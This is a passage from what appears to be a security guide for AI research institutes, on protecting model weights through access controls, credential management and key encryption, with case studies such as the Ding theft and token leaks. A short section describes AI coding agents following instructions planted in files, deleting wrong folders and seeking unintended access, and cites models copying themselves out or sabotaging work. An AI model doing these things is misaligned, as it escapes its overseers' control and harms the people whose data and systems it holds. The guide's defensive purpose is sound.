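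A dishonest employee can copy the weights within the four-hour limit. At one gigabit per second, copying the 132-gigabyte Apertus checkpoint takes about 18 minutes. The right to copy weights out of their store therefore needs a stronger control than a time limit.

That control is two-party authorisation, a rule that a sensitive action needs approval from a second person. For copying weights, it could work like this:

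1. The requester names the exact checkpoint, the destination, the reason and the time by which the copy will be deleted.
2. A second person, from outside the requester's project if possible, checks the reason and the destination. The system refuses an approval from the requester's own account.
3. The system makes the copy itself. The requester never gets general permission to read the store.
4. The log records both names and a fingerprint of the file, a short value computed from its contents.
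5. On the deletion date, someone confirms that the copy has gone.

Each approval to copy restricted weights should cover one file and one destination, and expire after a day if unused. Changing the approval rule must also require two people, or an administrator could switch it off, make a copy and switch it back on. Small groups have trouble finding a second person who is independent and available. Naming two deputies usually solves this, and an institute that copies restricted weights once a month will lose little time. If requests arrive every hour, the approver will probably stop reading them, and the organisation should ask why its researchers need so many copies.

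An organisation keeps an emergency account that bypasses the usual approval for times when the normal route fails, for example when the login system is down and a training run is about to lose its data. Opening the account might require two people, one with the password and one with access to a hardware key in a safe. Using it should alert several people at once, and the access should expire within hours. On the next working day, someone who did not use the account compares the log with the stated reason and changes the password. The organisation should practise this twice a year, because staff who can't get the emergency account to work will create their own.

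### The Linwei Ding case

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI supercomputers. The superseding indictment describes fairly strong security at Google, including two-factor login, logs of file transfers and a system that monitored data leaving the network. Google also restricted its most sensitive information to employees whose duties related to it, including Ding.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the Google engineer uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. He copied text from the original documents into the Notes application on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him evade the system that monitored transfers. The department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that evidence at the trial covered more than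 2,000 pages. They contained designs for Google's AI chips and networking hardware, and for the software that links thousands of chips into one computer. The charges did not concern model weights.

Google found those uploads on or about 29 December 2023, some 19 months after the first. Earlier that month, it had noticed that he uploaded further files from China to a second personal account on 2 December. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had destroyed all his copies. He did not mention the earlier files. He resigned later that month. Google did not suspend his access or search his past activity until it learned, three days after he resigned, that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. The search revealed the earlier uploads.

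Trial evidence showed that Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer after he had signed the statement and less than two weeks before he resigned. Cutting off his access to Google on 8 December would not have stopped this, because the files were already in his personal account. A search of his history that day might have led Google to the account in time. Google already had the records, so the three-week delay came from how it used them.

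In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions but upheld the others, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. He found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that at the sentencing on 1 September, Chhabria called the thefts a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding received one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and an order to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026).

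The Justice Department and Ding are both appealing. The department wants the espionage counts restored, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is contesting his conviction. In October 2026 the US State Department imposed sanctions on his company and four others.

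Least privilege might have reduced the loss, but it would not have prevented all of it, since Ding needed some of the information for his job. His duties included software for GPUs, the general-purpose AI chips that Google buys from another company, while many of the stolen documents described TPUs, the chips that Google designs itself. It is unclear from the indictment whether he needed such detailed TPU specifications, but the owner of those documents should have checked regularly whether he did.

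The case also shows that a control that relies on a second person can fail when that person wants to be helpful. At Ding's request, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google office on three days in December 2023 so that he would appear to be at work while he was in China. Approvers can make the same mistake, so they need to know that they are expected to ask questions and that a refusal won't count against them.

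### Jobs and agents as identities of their own

On a research cluster, the scheduler normally runs a job under the account of the person who submitted it, so the job can read everything that person can. If a researcher with access to patient records tests a program downloaded from the internet, that program can read the records too.

A separate service account for each kind of job limits that job to the access it needs. The training job can read the training data and add checkpoints, but it can't publish anything. It also can't read the test answers, so they are less likely to end up in the training data. The evaluation job can read the test questions, call the model and save scores, but it can't write checkpoints, so a malicious evaluation program can't alter the model. Hugging Face (2026) lets organisations add service accounts to resource groups, and since June 2026 automated jobs have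 been able to publish models there without a stored token.

AI coding agents need their own identities even more. The simplest way to run an agent is from a researcher's terminal, where it inherits her credentials, permissions and access to files. She may not use most of these in an ordinary week, and she would notice if a file contained an instruction to upload a dataset. An agent might follow that instruction, because language models do not reliably distinguish the text they are analysing from the instructions they should follow. It may also misunderstand its task and delete the wrong folder, or seek access nobody intended it to have, as Claude models did in the incidents Anthropic disclosed. If the agent acts under the researcher's name, the log won't show which of them was responsible.

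Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, note that frontier companies' internal models often have access to training infrastructure, weights and security controls. They treat misbehaviour by these models and insider threats from staff as separate risks that can cause the same harms, including theft of the weights. The EU code of practice counts models that copy themselves to outside systems or sabotage work among insider threats.

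An agent should have only the rights that its user has and the task requires. If an agent has broader rights than its user, the user can get around access restrictions through it. For example, an evaluator who is not allowed to read patient records could ask a shared agent to summarise them.

An agent repairing a slow evaluation script needs to read the evaluation code, propose changes on a separate branch, and run short tests with a small public model. It does not need the patient model, the hospital's data or any publishing credential. Its access can end when the task does, and the log should record both the agent and the person who started it. Any agents it starts should get no more rights than it has.

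File permissions alone are not quite enough. If the agent can edit a script that the training job will run later, it can make that job do anything the job is allowed to do, including read restricted data. A person therefore has to review the change before a more privileged job runs it. The agent must not be able to approve its own changes or act as the second person required for copying weights.

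Some researchers will object that these limits make agents much less useful. Delaney and colleagues themselves expect that models meant to automate AI research will need extensive access to code, training systems and computing power. Asking a person to approve every small step works poorly because people soon click "yes" without reading. A better compromise is to let the agent work freely in a separate environment, with artificial patient records and a small model, and to check its output carefully before it leaves. This works well for writing and testing code, but less well for managing a large training run, where a realistic copy would cost too much. In that case the organisation has to accept more risk or keep a person in charge of the run.

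### Finding access that nobody needs

An access review compares three lists: who has access, taken from the systems; who should have it, taken from staff and project records; and who has used it, taken from the logs. Each common failure appears as a mismatch between these lists.

Shared accounts appear in the first list but match no single person in the second. The logs may also show the same account logging in from two cities at once. Groups create shared accounts for convenience, often for a piece of laboratory equipment or an old project, and afterwards nobody can tell who did what or withdraw access from only one user. A shared credential with more access than it needed played a part in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. The remedy is to give each person an individual account and each program a service account.

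Permissions also accumulate. Someone who has worked on four projects in five years may still have access to all four. People in this position are often the group's most trusted and longest-serving members. The logs are most useful here because they show which permissions nobody has used for months. Some of these are still needed, such as those for an annual release, so the owner should ask before removing them.

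An access review can miss administrators because many permission lists leave them out. A storage administrator may be able to read every file without appearing as a member of any project. On Hugging Face, an organisation's administrators can manage all resource groups and move repositories in and out of them. The reviewer should therefore check who could obtain access to each system, as well as who has it now. Administrators need broad rights, but an organisation can have fewer of them, and they can use one account for administration and another for email and research. Their actions should go to a log that they cannot edit, and somebody else should read it.

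The asset's owner should review who has access, because the IT department can't judge whether a researcher still needs a dataset. An owner given a list of 200 names and an "approve all" button will probably approve everyone. Reviews work better when the list shows when each person last used their access, and when anyone the owner doesn't actively confirm is removed. For gated repositories on Hugging Face, the downloadable access report can serve as the starting list.

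Delaney and colleagues recommend that frontier developers tell regulators, in confidence, how many people have each level of access. A small institute can keep a similar count for its own use, recording how many people and programs hold each of the five rights over each restricted model. If the number who can read the weights rises from 6 to 15 in a quarter, the owner should be able to name the nine new people or programs and their tasks.

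Permission lists can be wrong, so the institute should also test them. A tester uses test accounts to try to download the patient model as an evaluator, delete an old checkpoint as the training job, publish a release as a coding agent, and approve their own request to copy weights. Each attempt should fail and leave an entry in the log. The tester then checks whether any accounts, keys or scheduled jobs belonging to the last person who left the institute still work.

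## Issuing, storing and revoking credentials

Someone issues a credential, and a person or program stores and uses it. Later, someone should replace it (rotation), disable the old one (revocation) and check that the old one no longer works. People can't start work without the first steps, but they can skip the later ones, such as revoking a former student's SSH key to the cluster, without causing any trouble until an intruder finds the key.

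People often fail to revoke leaked credentials, according to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). GitGuardian sells tools that find credentials on GitHub, the largest platform for sharing code. In January 2026 it retested credentials leaked there that had worked in 2022, and more than 64 percent were still valid.

### Choosing what to issue

A password works for anyone who knows it. An attacker can guess it, find it in an old leak, or capture it with a fake login page. A code from a phone helps against guessing and old leaks, but a fake page can capture the code too and pass it to the real site within seconds.

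A hardware security key, a small device that plugs into a laptop, protects against phishing. It holds a private key that never leaves the device, and uses it to sign a one-off challenge from the website. The signature covers the site's address, so a signature made for a fake page is useless on the real one. People lose these devices, so each person needs two. An institute that can't afford them for everyone should start with administrators, people who publish releases and people who approve copies of weights. Malware can still steal the file that keeps a browser logged in, so sessions on important accounts should be short.

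Nobody is there to touch a device and authenticate when a job runs overnight, so programs mostly use tokens and API keys, which work for anyone who copies them. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which are programs that connect AI models to outside tools and data. Of these, 53 percent relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5 percent used OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access on a user's behalf.

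The damage someone can do with a copied token depends on its permissions. A broad token gives its holder either all of its owner's access or read access to everything the owner can read. A fine-grained token gives access only to listed repositories, with set permissions for each.

In November 2023, the security company Lasso found 1,681 working Hugging Face tokens exposed on GitHub and Hugging Face. They gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations. *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) describes searching both sites for the prefix that starts every Hugging Face token. GitHub showed only the first 100 matches, so Lanyado repeated the search with different pairs of letters after the prefix. Lanyado then checked each token with Hugging Face's `whoami` function, which returns the token's owner, organisations and rights. Tokens from 655 users could write as well as read,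 77 of them to organisations' repositories. These organisations included the makers of Llama 2, Bloom and Pythia, all widely used open models. Lasso demonstrated the access by creating a new repository under Meta's name. If the tokens had been fine-grained, most of these leaks would have exposed only one or two repositories.

Hugging Face's Spaces service hosts small applications and lets developers save the keys an application needs in its settings. According to the company's *Space secrets leak disclosure*, in 2024 it detected unauthorised access and suspected that an intruder had reached some of these secrets. It revoked a number of Hugging Face tokens stored there and made fine-grained tokens the default. It also removed organisation tokens, which had made it harder to trace who did what. The stored secrets could include keys to other companies' services, which only the keys' owners could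 replace. The disclosure does not give the number of victims, and *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cautions against concluding more from it than that the company detected access and treated the secrets as exposed.

### Temporary tokens for jobs

With workload identity, a job proves its identity and receives a temporary token, so no token has to be stored. At the 60-person institute, for example, the platform that starts the nightly evaluation also gives it a signed statement naming the code repository, the branch and the job. The job sends this statement to the service that holds the models, which checks the signature, finds a rule that allows this evaluation to read this model, and returns a token that works for an hour. A longer job requests a new token before the hour is up. The option to publish on Hugging Face without a stored token also leaves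 no token in the settings to steal.

The rule for which jobs can get a token needs as much care as the token's permissions. If it accepts any job from any branch, anyone who can edit a branch can get a token for the patient model. Workload identity also doesn't stop an intruder who has taken over a permitted job, because they can keep requesting new tokens.

Many university clusters don't support it yet. The next best choice is a fine-grained token for each kind of job, set to expire soon after the work should end. For a training run that lasts months, the team should test renewal before the run starts. Otherwise the token may expire when nobody is available to renew it, and the job will no longer be able to save checkpoints to outside storage.

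### How long a leaked token is useful

Suppose a token has a lifetime L and leaks at a random moment, and someone revokes it a time D after the leak, with D no longer than L. The life it has left when it leaks is equally likely to be anything from zero to L. With probability D/L, it has less than D left, and then it expires by itself after D/2 on average. Otherwise it works until someone revokes it, after D. The expected exposure is therefore

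(D/L) × (D/2) + (1 − D/L) × D = D − D²/(2L)

If nobody notices the leak, the token simply expires, so D equals L and the average exposure is L/2.

| Lifetime | Revoked after | Expected exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 365 days | Never | 182.5 days |
| 365 days | 30 days | 28.8 days |
| 90 days | 30 days | 25 days |
| 365 days | 1 day | Just under 1 day |
| 1 hour | Never | 30 minutes |

If a team takes a month to react to a leaked credential, cutting the credential's lifetime from a year to 90 days shortens the exposure by less than four days. Reacting within a day shortens it by four weeks. A short lifetime helps most when nobody notices the leak.

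The formula gives too low a figure for keys that someone pastes into code on the day they are issued, because almost their whole lifetime remains. It also measures only time, not harm. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that the security researcher HD Moore put traceable test keys for Amazon's cloud into nearly two million requests to AI services. Attackers used some of the keys within hours and added their own user accounts to keep their access. Revoking the key doesn't remove these accounts, so someone has to look for them separately.

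### A link valid until 2051

Microsoft's AI researchers published image-recognition models on GitHub through a link to the company's Azure cloud storage. The link contained a SAS token, a signature that gives access to anyone who has the link. In June 2023 the cloud security company Wiz discovered that the token gave access to the entire storage account. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* describes 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers that contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. Visitors could also overwrite files, so an attacker could have put malicious code into the models. According to Fortune (2023), Microsoft said the leak exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk.

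The link became public in July 2020 and was due to expire on 5 October 2021. The next day, someone extended it by 30 years. Microsoft revoked it on 24 June 2023, two days after Wiz reported it. An expiry date therefore helps only if whoever renews the access has to consider whether it is still needed.

Azure had no record of the link. A user's browser creates this type of token by signing it with the storage account's master key, so administrators can't list the tokens in circulation. To revoke one, they have to replace the master key, which breaks every other link signed with it. Wiz recommends keeping public files in a separate storage account and using another type of link that can last at most seven days. Before choosing any kind of credential, an organisation should check whether it can list all the copies it has issued and cancel one without affecting the rest.

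### Storing secrets where programs can use them

A secret is rarely stored in only one place. In the Shai-Hulud 2 attack, malicious JavaScript packages collected secrets from the machines that installed them. GitGuardian analysed what the attackers took from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. On average, each working secret was in about eight places on the same machine, such as settings files, build outputs and tool caches. Most of the machines were automated build servers, which researchers may never look at.

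On a shared cluster, other users may be able to read the file that holds a token. Aikido (2026) reports that versions 0.10.0 to 1.15.0 of Hugging Face's Python library often saved tokens in files that every user of the machine could read. Version 1.16.0 fixed this. Administrators of older installations should update the library, check the permissions on existing token files and replace any token that others could have read.

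A secrets manager keeps credentials encrypted in one place, gives each only to authorised people and programs, and records every retrieval. A job logs in to the manager when it starts, fetches the credential and keeps it in memory. Nobody has to put the credential in the code, and replacing it means changing one entry instead of searching through scripts. The job has to prove its identity to the manager, and workload identity lets it do so without another stored password. A small laboratory doesn't have to run its own manager, because the main cloud providers and most services that build and test code offer one.

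The program can still leak the secret after fetching it. In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) analysed 972,546 public AI applications on Hugging Face and two similar platforms. They flagged 936 applications on Hugging Face that took secrets from the platform's settings, as its guidelines recommend, but might then print them in logs that anyone could read. They checked 500 by hand and confirmed 94 leaks, so the true total is probably nearer 180 than 936. Developers often print all of a program's settings to find out why it has failed, but they should leave out the secrets.

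AI agents also create new copies of credentials. The coding agent Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command. If the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves the exact command in a settings file, along with any password the command contains. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of these files. Scanners often missed them because a password typed into a command can look like any other word. The agent's folder should stay out of the code repository. It's safer still if the agent never has access to the secret. Instead, it sends a request for an approved action to a separate program, which adds the credential, performs the action and returns only the result.

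### Scanning, and why deletion is not enough

If a researcher commits a token to a Git repository and deletes it in a later commit, the token stays in the history, where anyone with a copy of the repository can read it with one command. The team can rewrite the history to remove the token, but this doesn't change copies that other people have already made. The researcher should therefore revoke the token before rewriting the history.

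Wiz's *Exposure Report* (November 2025) describes a search for leftover credentials at the private AI companies on the Forbes AI 50 list that use GitHub. Wiz searched full commit histories, deleted copies of repositories, build logs and employees' personal repositories, and found verified leaks at 65 percent of the companies. The figure doesn't mean that two thirds of them had left their models open, because Wiz searched places that ordinary scanners skip and counted any company with a single leaked key of any importance. One token, found in a deleted copy, did give access to about 1,000 private models. Almost half of Wiz's warnings didn't reach the company or got no answer. A public address for security reports, checked every day, would fix much of that at very little cost.

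A secret scanner searches files for the fixed prefixes of known tokens and for long random strings. Some scanners then send a harmless request to the service to see whether the token works. The best time to scan is before a commit leaves the researcher's computer, when a mistake is still easy to undo. GitHub's push protection scans code when it reaches the platform and blocks uploads that contain credentials it recognises.

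For *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026), Truffle Security, which makes the scanner TruffleHog, searched a copy of 224 million public repositories collected by August 2025 and, in July 2026, tested the credentials it found. Push protection had roughly halved the rate at which the credentials it recognises reached public code, but 51.8 percent of the credentials that still worked were of kinds it doesn't recognise. Half of the working credentials had been public for more than 784 days. The copy contained no commit history, so the real number of working credentials must be higher.

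Hugging Face's scanning for secrets also has gaps. Gu and colleagues found 2,934 different tokens written directly into the source code of 3,209 applications there. On Replicate, another platform, an official application contained a token from the company's own team, and 76 other applications inherited it by building on the same container. Datasets need scanning before release too. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reports 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 public datasets.

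GitGuardian counted 1,275,105 leaked credentials for AI services in public GitHub code in 2025, 81 percent more than in 2024. Companies that sell scanners produced most of these figures, and their totals depend on what their tools can recognise. Counts of credentials that still worked are more reliable than counts of strings that look like credentials. Private repositories are no safer. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2 percent of internal repositories and 5.6 percent of public ones, perhaps because people feel less need to be careful when a repository is private.

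### The supercomputer intrusions of 2020

An SSH key pair consists of a private key, which should stay with the user, and a public key, which goes on each machine the user wants to reach. Researchers with accounts on several clusters sometimes leave a private key on one cluster so they can log in to the next.

In May 2020 intruders used stolen SSH credentials to break into research computers across Europe. The security team of the European Grid Infrastructure, which links research computing centres, said the attacker was "hopping from one victim to another" (Infosecurity Magazine). WeLiveSecurity (2020) reports that the team could not confirm how the credentials were stolen, and that there were also victims in China and North America.

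The way people used SSH made this easy. Davenport, who led the response at the University of Bath, describes the attack there in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (2026). A user's SSH files list the machines the user has visited, and may include the username and key for each. The private key may have no passphrase, and an administrator who has only the public key cannot check.

The UK's national supercomputer, ARCHER, was offline from 11 to 21 May after an intrusion. According to the *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report* (Simpson, Whiting and colleagues, 2020), staff reset every user's password and SSH key, changed the administrators' and system credentials, hardened the machine and restored its local files to their state before the intrusion. From then on, users needed both a password and a key. Self-service account requests rose from 226 in April to 2,476 in May as users replaced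 their credentials. The University of Duisburg-Essen reports that its own supercomputer stayed offline until September.

Bath had 25,000 users and online exams starting on 18 May, so it reset the passwords only of people who had used its cluster between 3 and 15 May, rather than everyone's. Davenport thinks this was right, but admits that the team wasn't as clear as it should have been about which users were affected. He also found that the university's mail system had been marking the incident emails as spam.

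A centre can now reduce the risk from stolen SSH keys by issuing SSH certificates. The user logs in with a second factor, and a central service signs their key for a set period, such as one day, after which a stolen copy no longer works. Users can also connect from their own laptop through one cluster to a second without leaving a private key on either cluster.

### A rotation drill

GitGuardian blames the slow pace of revocation on teams' fear that a new credential will break something. A drill shows what would break while there is still time to fix it. The institute could start with the token that its evaluation jobs use to read private models:

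1. List every program that uses the token, from the secrets manager's records, the model store's logs and a search of the code.
2. Issue a new token with only the rights these programs need and an expiry date, and put it in the secrets manager.
3. Move one job to the new token and check that it finishes, then move the rest.
4. Watch the logs until nothing has used the old token for a full cycle of work, such as a week if the slowest job runs weekly.
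5. Revoke the old token.
6. Try to read a private model with it from another machine. The service should refuse.

After a leak, the team should revoke the credential immediately if misuse would do more harm than an outage, as is nearly always the case for a token that can publish models. If the token only reads data for a training run, the team might take an hour to switch the run over first, as long as somebody watches the logs until the token is revoked. The team must also work out how many other credentials the intruder could have seen. After the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face replaced the credentials it knew about and then began a wider rotation as a precaution.

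Some jobs will probably break. A training run that read the token at the start will keep using the old token until someone restarts the run. Slurm normally copies a user's settings into a job at submission, so a job queued for two days may start with a token that no longer exists. A demonstration server may have the token in its container, and a monthly backup may not fail until three weeks later. The team should add each of these to the list in step 1 and, where possible, change the job to fetch the token from the secrets manager.

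The drill is complete when the record contains the time of revocation, the refused request, and a successful run of every job on the list. The refused request has to be sent directly to the service rather than through a client library. In 2023, Hugging Face's Python library rejected the organisation tokens that the company had retired, but Lanyado changed a few lines of the library and could still use them to download private models. Hugging Face suggests scanning again after a rotation to check that the old secret is reported as "unverified". This is a useful extra check, but a scanner may also fail to verify a working token because the service is down.

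The drill measures the time from the decision to rotate a token to the refusal of a request that uses the old one. This is the shortest D the institute can expect after a real leak, because the drill leaves out the time needed to notice the leak. If the drill takes four days, most of them spent finding out who uses the token, a better list of who uses each token will reduce exposure more than a shorter expiry date.

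## Encrypting models and datasets and managing the keys

A leaked token stops working as soon as the service refuses it, but an encryption key works without any service. Anyone who has the key and a copy of the encrypted file can read that file on their own computer for as long as they keep both. It is therefore easy to replace a key without stopping a thief from reading the file.

### Envelope encryption

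Suppose the institute wants to encrypt a checkpoint of 1.6 terabytes, which the training software saves as 320 files, or shards, of 5 gigabytes each. It keeps its keys in a key management service (KMS). Sending terabytes through the KMS would be far too slow, so the institute uses envelope encryption, which has two layers of keys:

1. The job asks the KMS for a data key for each shard. The KMS returns each one in two forms, one readable and one "wrapped", meaning encrypted with a master key that never leaves the KMS.
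2. The job encrypts the shard with the readable key. It normally uses AES-256, a standard cipher for large amounts of data, in a mode that also detects changes to the file.
3. The job stores the wrapped key beside the encrypted shard and erases the readable key from memory.
4. To open the shard later, a job sends the wrapped key to the KMS. The KMS checks the job's permission, logs the request and returns the readable key.

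A thief who copies the whole storage system gets encrypted shards and wrapped keys, and can't read either without the master key.

Most systems have a third layer, a root key that encrypts the master keys. The institute should have a separate master key for each project, so that it can disable the hospital model's key without stopping work on the next open model.

The root key is usually stored in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses its keys internally and doesn't release them. The KMS is the software that controls who may use which key. In 2024 the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised organisations to encrypt model weights, outputs and logs and to keep the keys in an HSM, according to IT Brew's *NSA rolls out security guidance for companies using AI systems*. A small institute rarely has to buy an HSM, because the large cloud providers run their key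 services on them.

An HSM stops people from copying a key, but an intruder with permission to use the key can still have the HSM unwrap every data key. The KMS log is the best place to detect this. A training job that resumes from a checkpoint needs 320 keys, so a job that requests 320,000 should trigger an alert.

### Keeping key administration away from the data

If one person runs both the storage and the KMS, encryption doesn't protect against that person or anyone who takes over their account. The key administrator should be able to create, disable and replace keys but not unwrap data keys. The storage administrator should be able to copy encrypted files but have no rights in the KMS. Only the jobs that need the model should be able to unwrap its keys, and they shouldn't be able to change any settings.

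Changing a key's permissions, like copying weights, should require two people. Otherwise, a key administrator could add themselves to the list of users. In an institute with only two IT staff, one can manage storage and the other the keys, with a project lead as the second approver.

Cloud storage services usually encrypt everything by default with a key that the provider manages, and decrypt it for anyone with a valid credential. This protects against a stolen disk, but not against a leaked link like Microsoft's, although many organisations believe it does.

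### Key states and periods of use

NIST SP 800-57, the main US guidance on key management, describes six states for a key. A pre-activation key exists but is not yet in use. An active key can encrypt and decrypt. A suspended key is temporarily out of use, for example while someone investigates an alarm. A deactivated key can't encrypt new data but can still decrypt old files. A compromised key is one that an unauthorised person may have, and a destroyed key no longer exists in any copy.

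The guidance also sets separate periods for encrypting and decrypting with each key, because people need to read old files long after they stop writing new ones. Revision 5, from 2020, suggests encrypting with a data key or a master key for no more than two years, and decrypting with it for up to three years after that. Research archives often last longer than five years, in which case the institute has to move old files to newer keys or have the person who accepts risk sign off on a longer period.

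The most damaging mistake is to destroy an active key without deactivating it first. If one forgotten checkpoint still depends on a master key, destroying the key makes the checkpoint unrecoverable. The administrator should first deactivate the key, then disable it completely for a few weeks and see which jobs fail. Cloud services usually enforce a waiting period before deletion for the same reason.

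When the agreement with the hospital ends, the institute can destroy every copy of the dataset's keys, which makes all the encrypted copies unreadable, including those in old backups. The institute still has to find and delete any readable copies that someone exported.

### When to rewrap and when to re-encrypt

Each data key is 32 bytes long, so the 320 keys of one checkpoint total about 10 kilobytes. To change the master key, the KMS unwraps these keys with the old master key and wraps them with the new one, leaving the 1.6 terabytes of encrypted weights unchanged. For 1,000 such checkpoints, the KMS processes about 10 megabytes of keys. Re-encrypting the weights would mean reading and rewriting 1.6 petabytes, which takes just over nine days at 2 gigabytes a second.

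| What happened | What to do |
|---|---|
| The master key has reached the end of its period | Rewrap the data keys |
| The institute moves to another KMS | Rewrap the data keys |
| A job printed a data key in a log | Re-encrypt that shard with a new data key |
| An intruder could use the KMS for a day | Re-encrypt every shard whose key the log shows the intruder unwrapped |
| The master key itself leaked | Re-encrypt everything under it |

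Rewrapping isn't enough in the last three cases because it leaves the data keys unchanged. Someone with the old master key and an old backup can unwrap the data keys in the backup and use them to decrypt the current files.

Automatic rotation in a cloud KMS often doesn't rewrap existing data keys. It typically creates a new version of the master key for new files and keeps the old version for existing ones. An administrator who sees "rotated" on the screen may wrongly assume that the old version no longer matters.

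Neither method protects a model once a thief has both its shards and their data keys. Re-encryption helps when an intruder may have obtained keys but hasn't yet copied the files. The institute should therefore cut off the intruder's access first. Because re-encrypting all the files takes nine days, it should then start with its most sensitive models rather than go in alphabetical order.

### Protecting weights while the model runs

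All of this is encryption at rest, which protects files in storage. To run a model, a job has to decrypt the weights into the memory of the processor and the AI chips. An administrator of the machine, or an intruder with the same rights, may be able to read them there.

Confidential computing tries to close this gap by keeping part of the memory inaccessible even to whoever runs the machine. It depends on attestation, in which the hardware proves what software it is running:

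1. The processor starts a sealed environment and computes a fingerprint of the software in it.
2. It signs a report containing the fingerprint, using a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The AI chip produces a report of its own.
3. The KMS checks the signatures, makes sure that the reports are new, and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software.
4. If everything matches, the KMS sends the data keys in a form that only this environment can open.

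If an administrator alters the program so that it saves the weights to disk, the fingerprint changes and the KMS does not release the keys.

NVIDIA's H100 was the first widely used AI chip to support confidential computing, when paired with a suitable AMD or Intel processor. The later Blackwell chips support it too, and NVIDIA has announced protection across a whole rack of chips for the Rubin generation. Phala, a company that sells confidential computing, tested the H100 in 2024 and measured a slowdown of less than 7 percent for most typical language-model queries, and almost none for large models. Most of the delay came from encrypting data as it moved between the processor and the H100. The extra work for staff may be a bigger burden than the slowdown, because somebody has to update the list of approved software with every patch, or the model will not restart.

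Attestation shows which program is running, but that program may have a flaw that lets an attacker extract the weights. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, a physical attack that uses equipment costing under $1,000 to read the traffic between a processor and its memory. They extracted the secret keys behind Intel's attestation, used them to forge reports, and showed that this also undermined the protection of NVIDIA's chips. Confidential computing is therefore much better at stopping a remote intruder or a curious administrator than someone who can open the server.

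For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would do most for AI security. Confidential computing came fourth in importance, and a purpose-built, tamper-proof module for holding weights came eighth. The institute can put off most of this, since RAND doesn't require confidential computing until SL4. The exception might be the patient model, if the institute has to run it on rented machines.

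### Signing keys

A signing key is used to prove who issued a token, certificate or release, not to keep it secret. Anyone who holds the key can create new ones that other systems accept as genuine. In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens, an attack that resetting the victims' passwords would not have stopped. They read email at 22 organisations, including US government departments, according to the US Cyber Safety Review Board.

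An institute may have several signing keys that it doesn't think of as assets. One signs the temporary tokens for jobs, another signs SSH certificates, and a third may sign model files before release. The master key of an Azure storage account is also a signing key, and one such key signed the link in the Microsoft leak. Each of these keys belongs in the inventory with the highest grade for confidentiality and integrity.

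Signing keys need different treatment from encryption keys. If the institute loses an encryption key, it loses the data encrypted with it, so it needs a backup. Replacing a lost signing key takes some work but loses no data, so the institute should keep as few copies as possible, preferably in an HSM. NIST suggests using a signing key for one to three years. The institute can destroy the private key on the day it stops signing with it and keep the public key to check old signatures.

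Replacing a stolen signing key only helps if every system that checks signatures also stops trusting the old key, so the institute needs a list of those systems before a theft happens.

### The warnings of December 2026

Even well-managed keys cannot protect data if the mathematics behind them can be broken, and three uses of cryptography now face different risks. Key exchange lets two computers agree on a secret over a public network, as at the start of a TLS connection (the protocol behind "https") or an SSH login. Signatures prove where data came from. Symmetric encryption, such as AES-256, uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt.

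Key exchange and signatures mostly rely on elliptic curves or RSA, both of which a large quantum computer could break. NIST has therefore standardised post-quantum replacements, mainly ML-KEM for key exchange and ML-DSA for signatures. AES-256 needs no replacement, and the NSA still includes it in the suite it wants classified systems to adopt (NSA, 2026, reported in UA.News' *NSA outlines six steps for post-quantum cryptography transition*). In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, but the attack did not affect systems in use, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

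On 2 December 2026 the NSA told operators of classified and military systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The agencies did not say which systems were affected, according to The Paypers. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that eight technology companies endorsed the guidance and that NIST's only statement names no algorithms either.

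Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch can't fix them. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies now plan to move their systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

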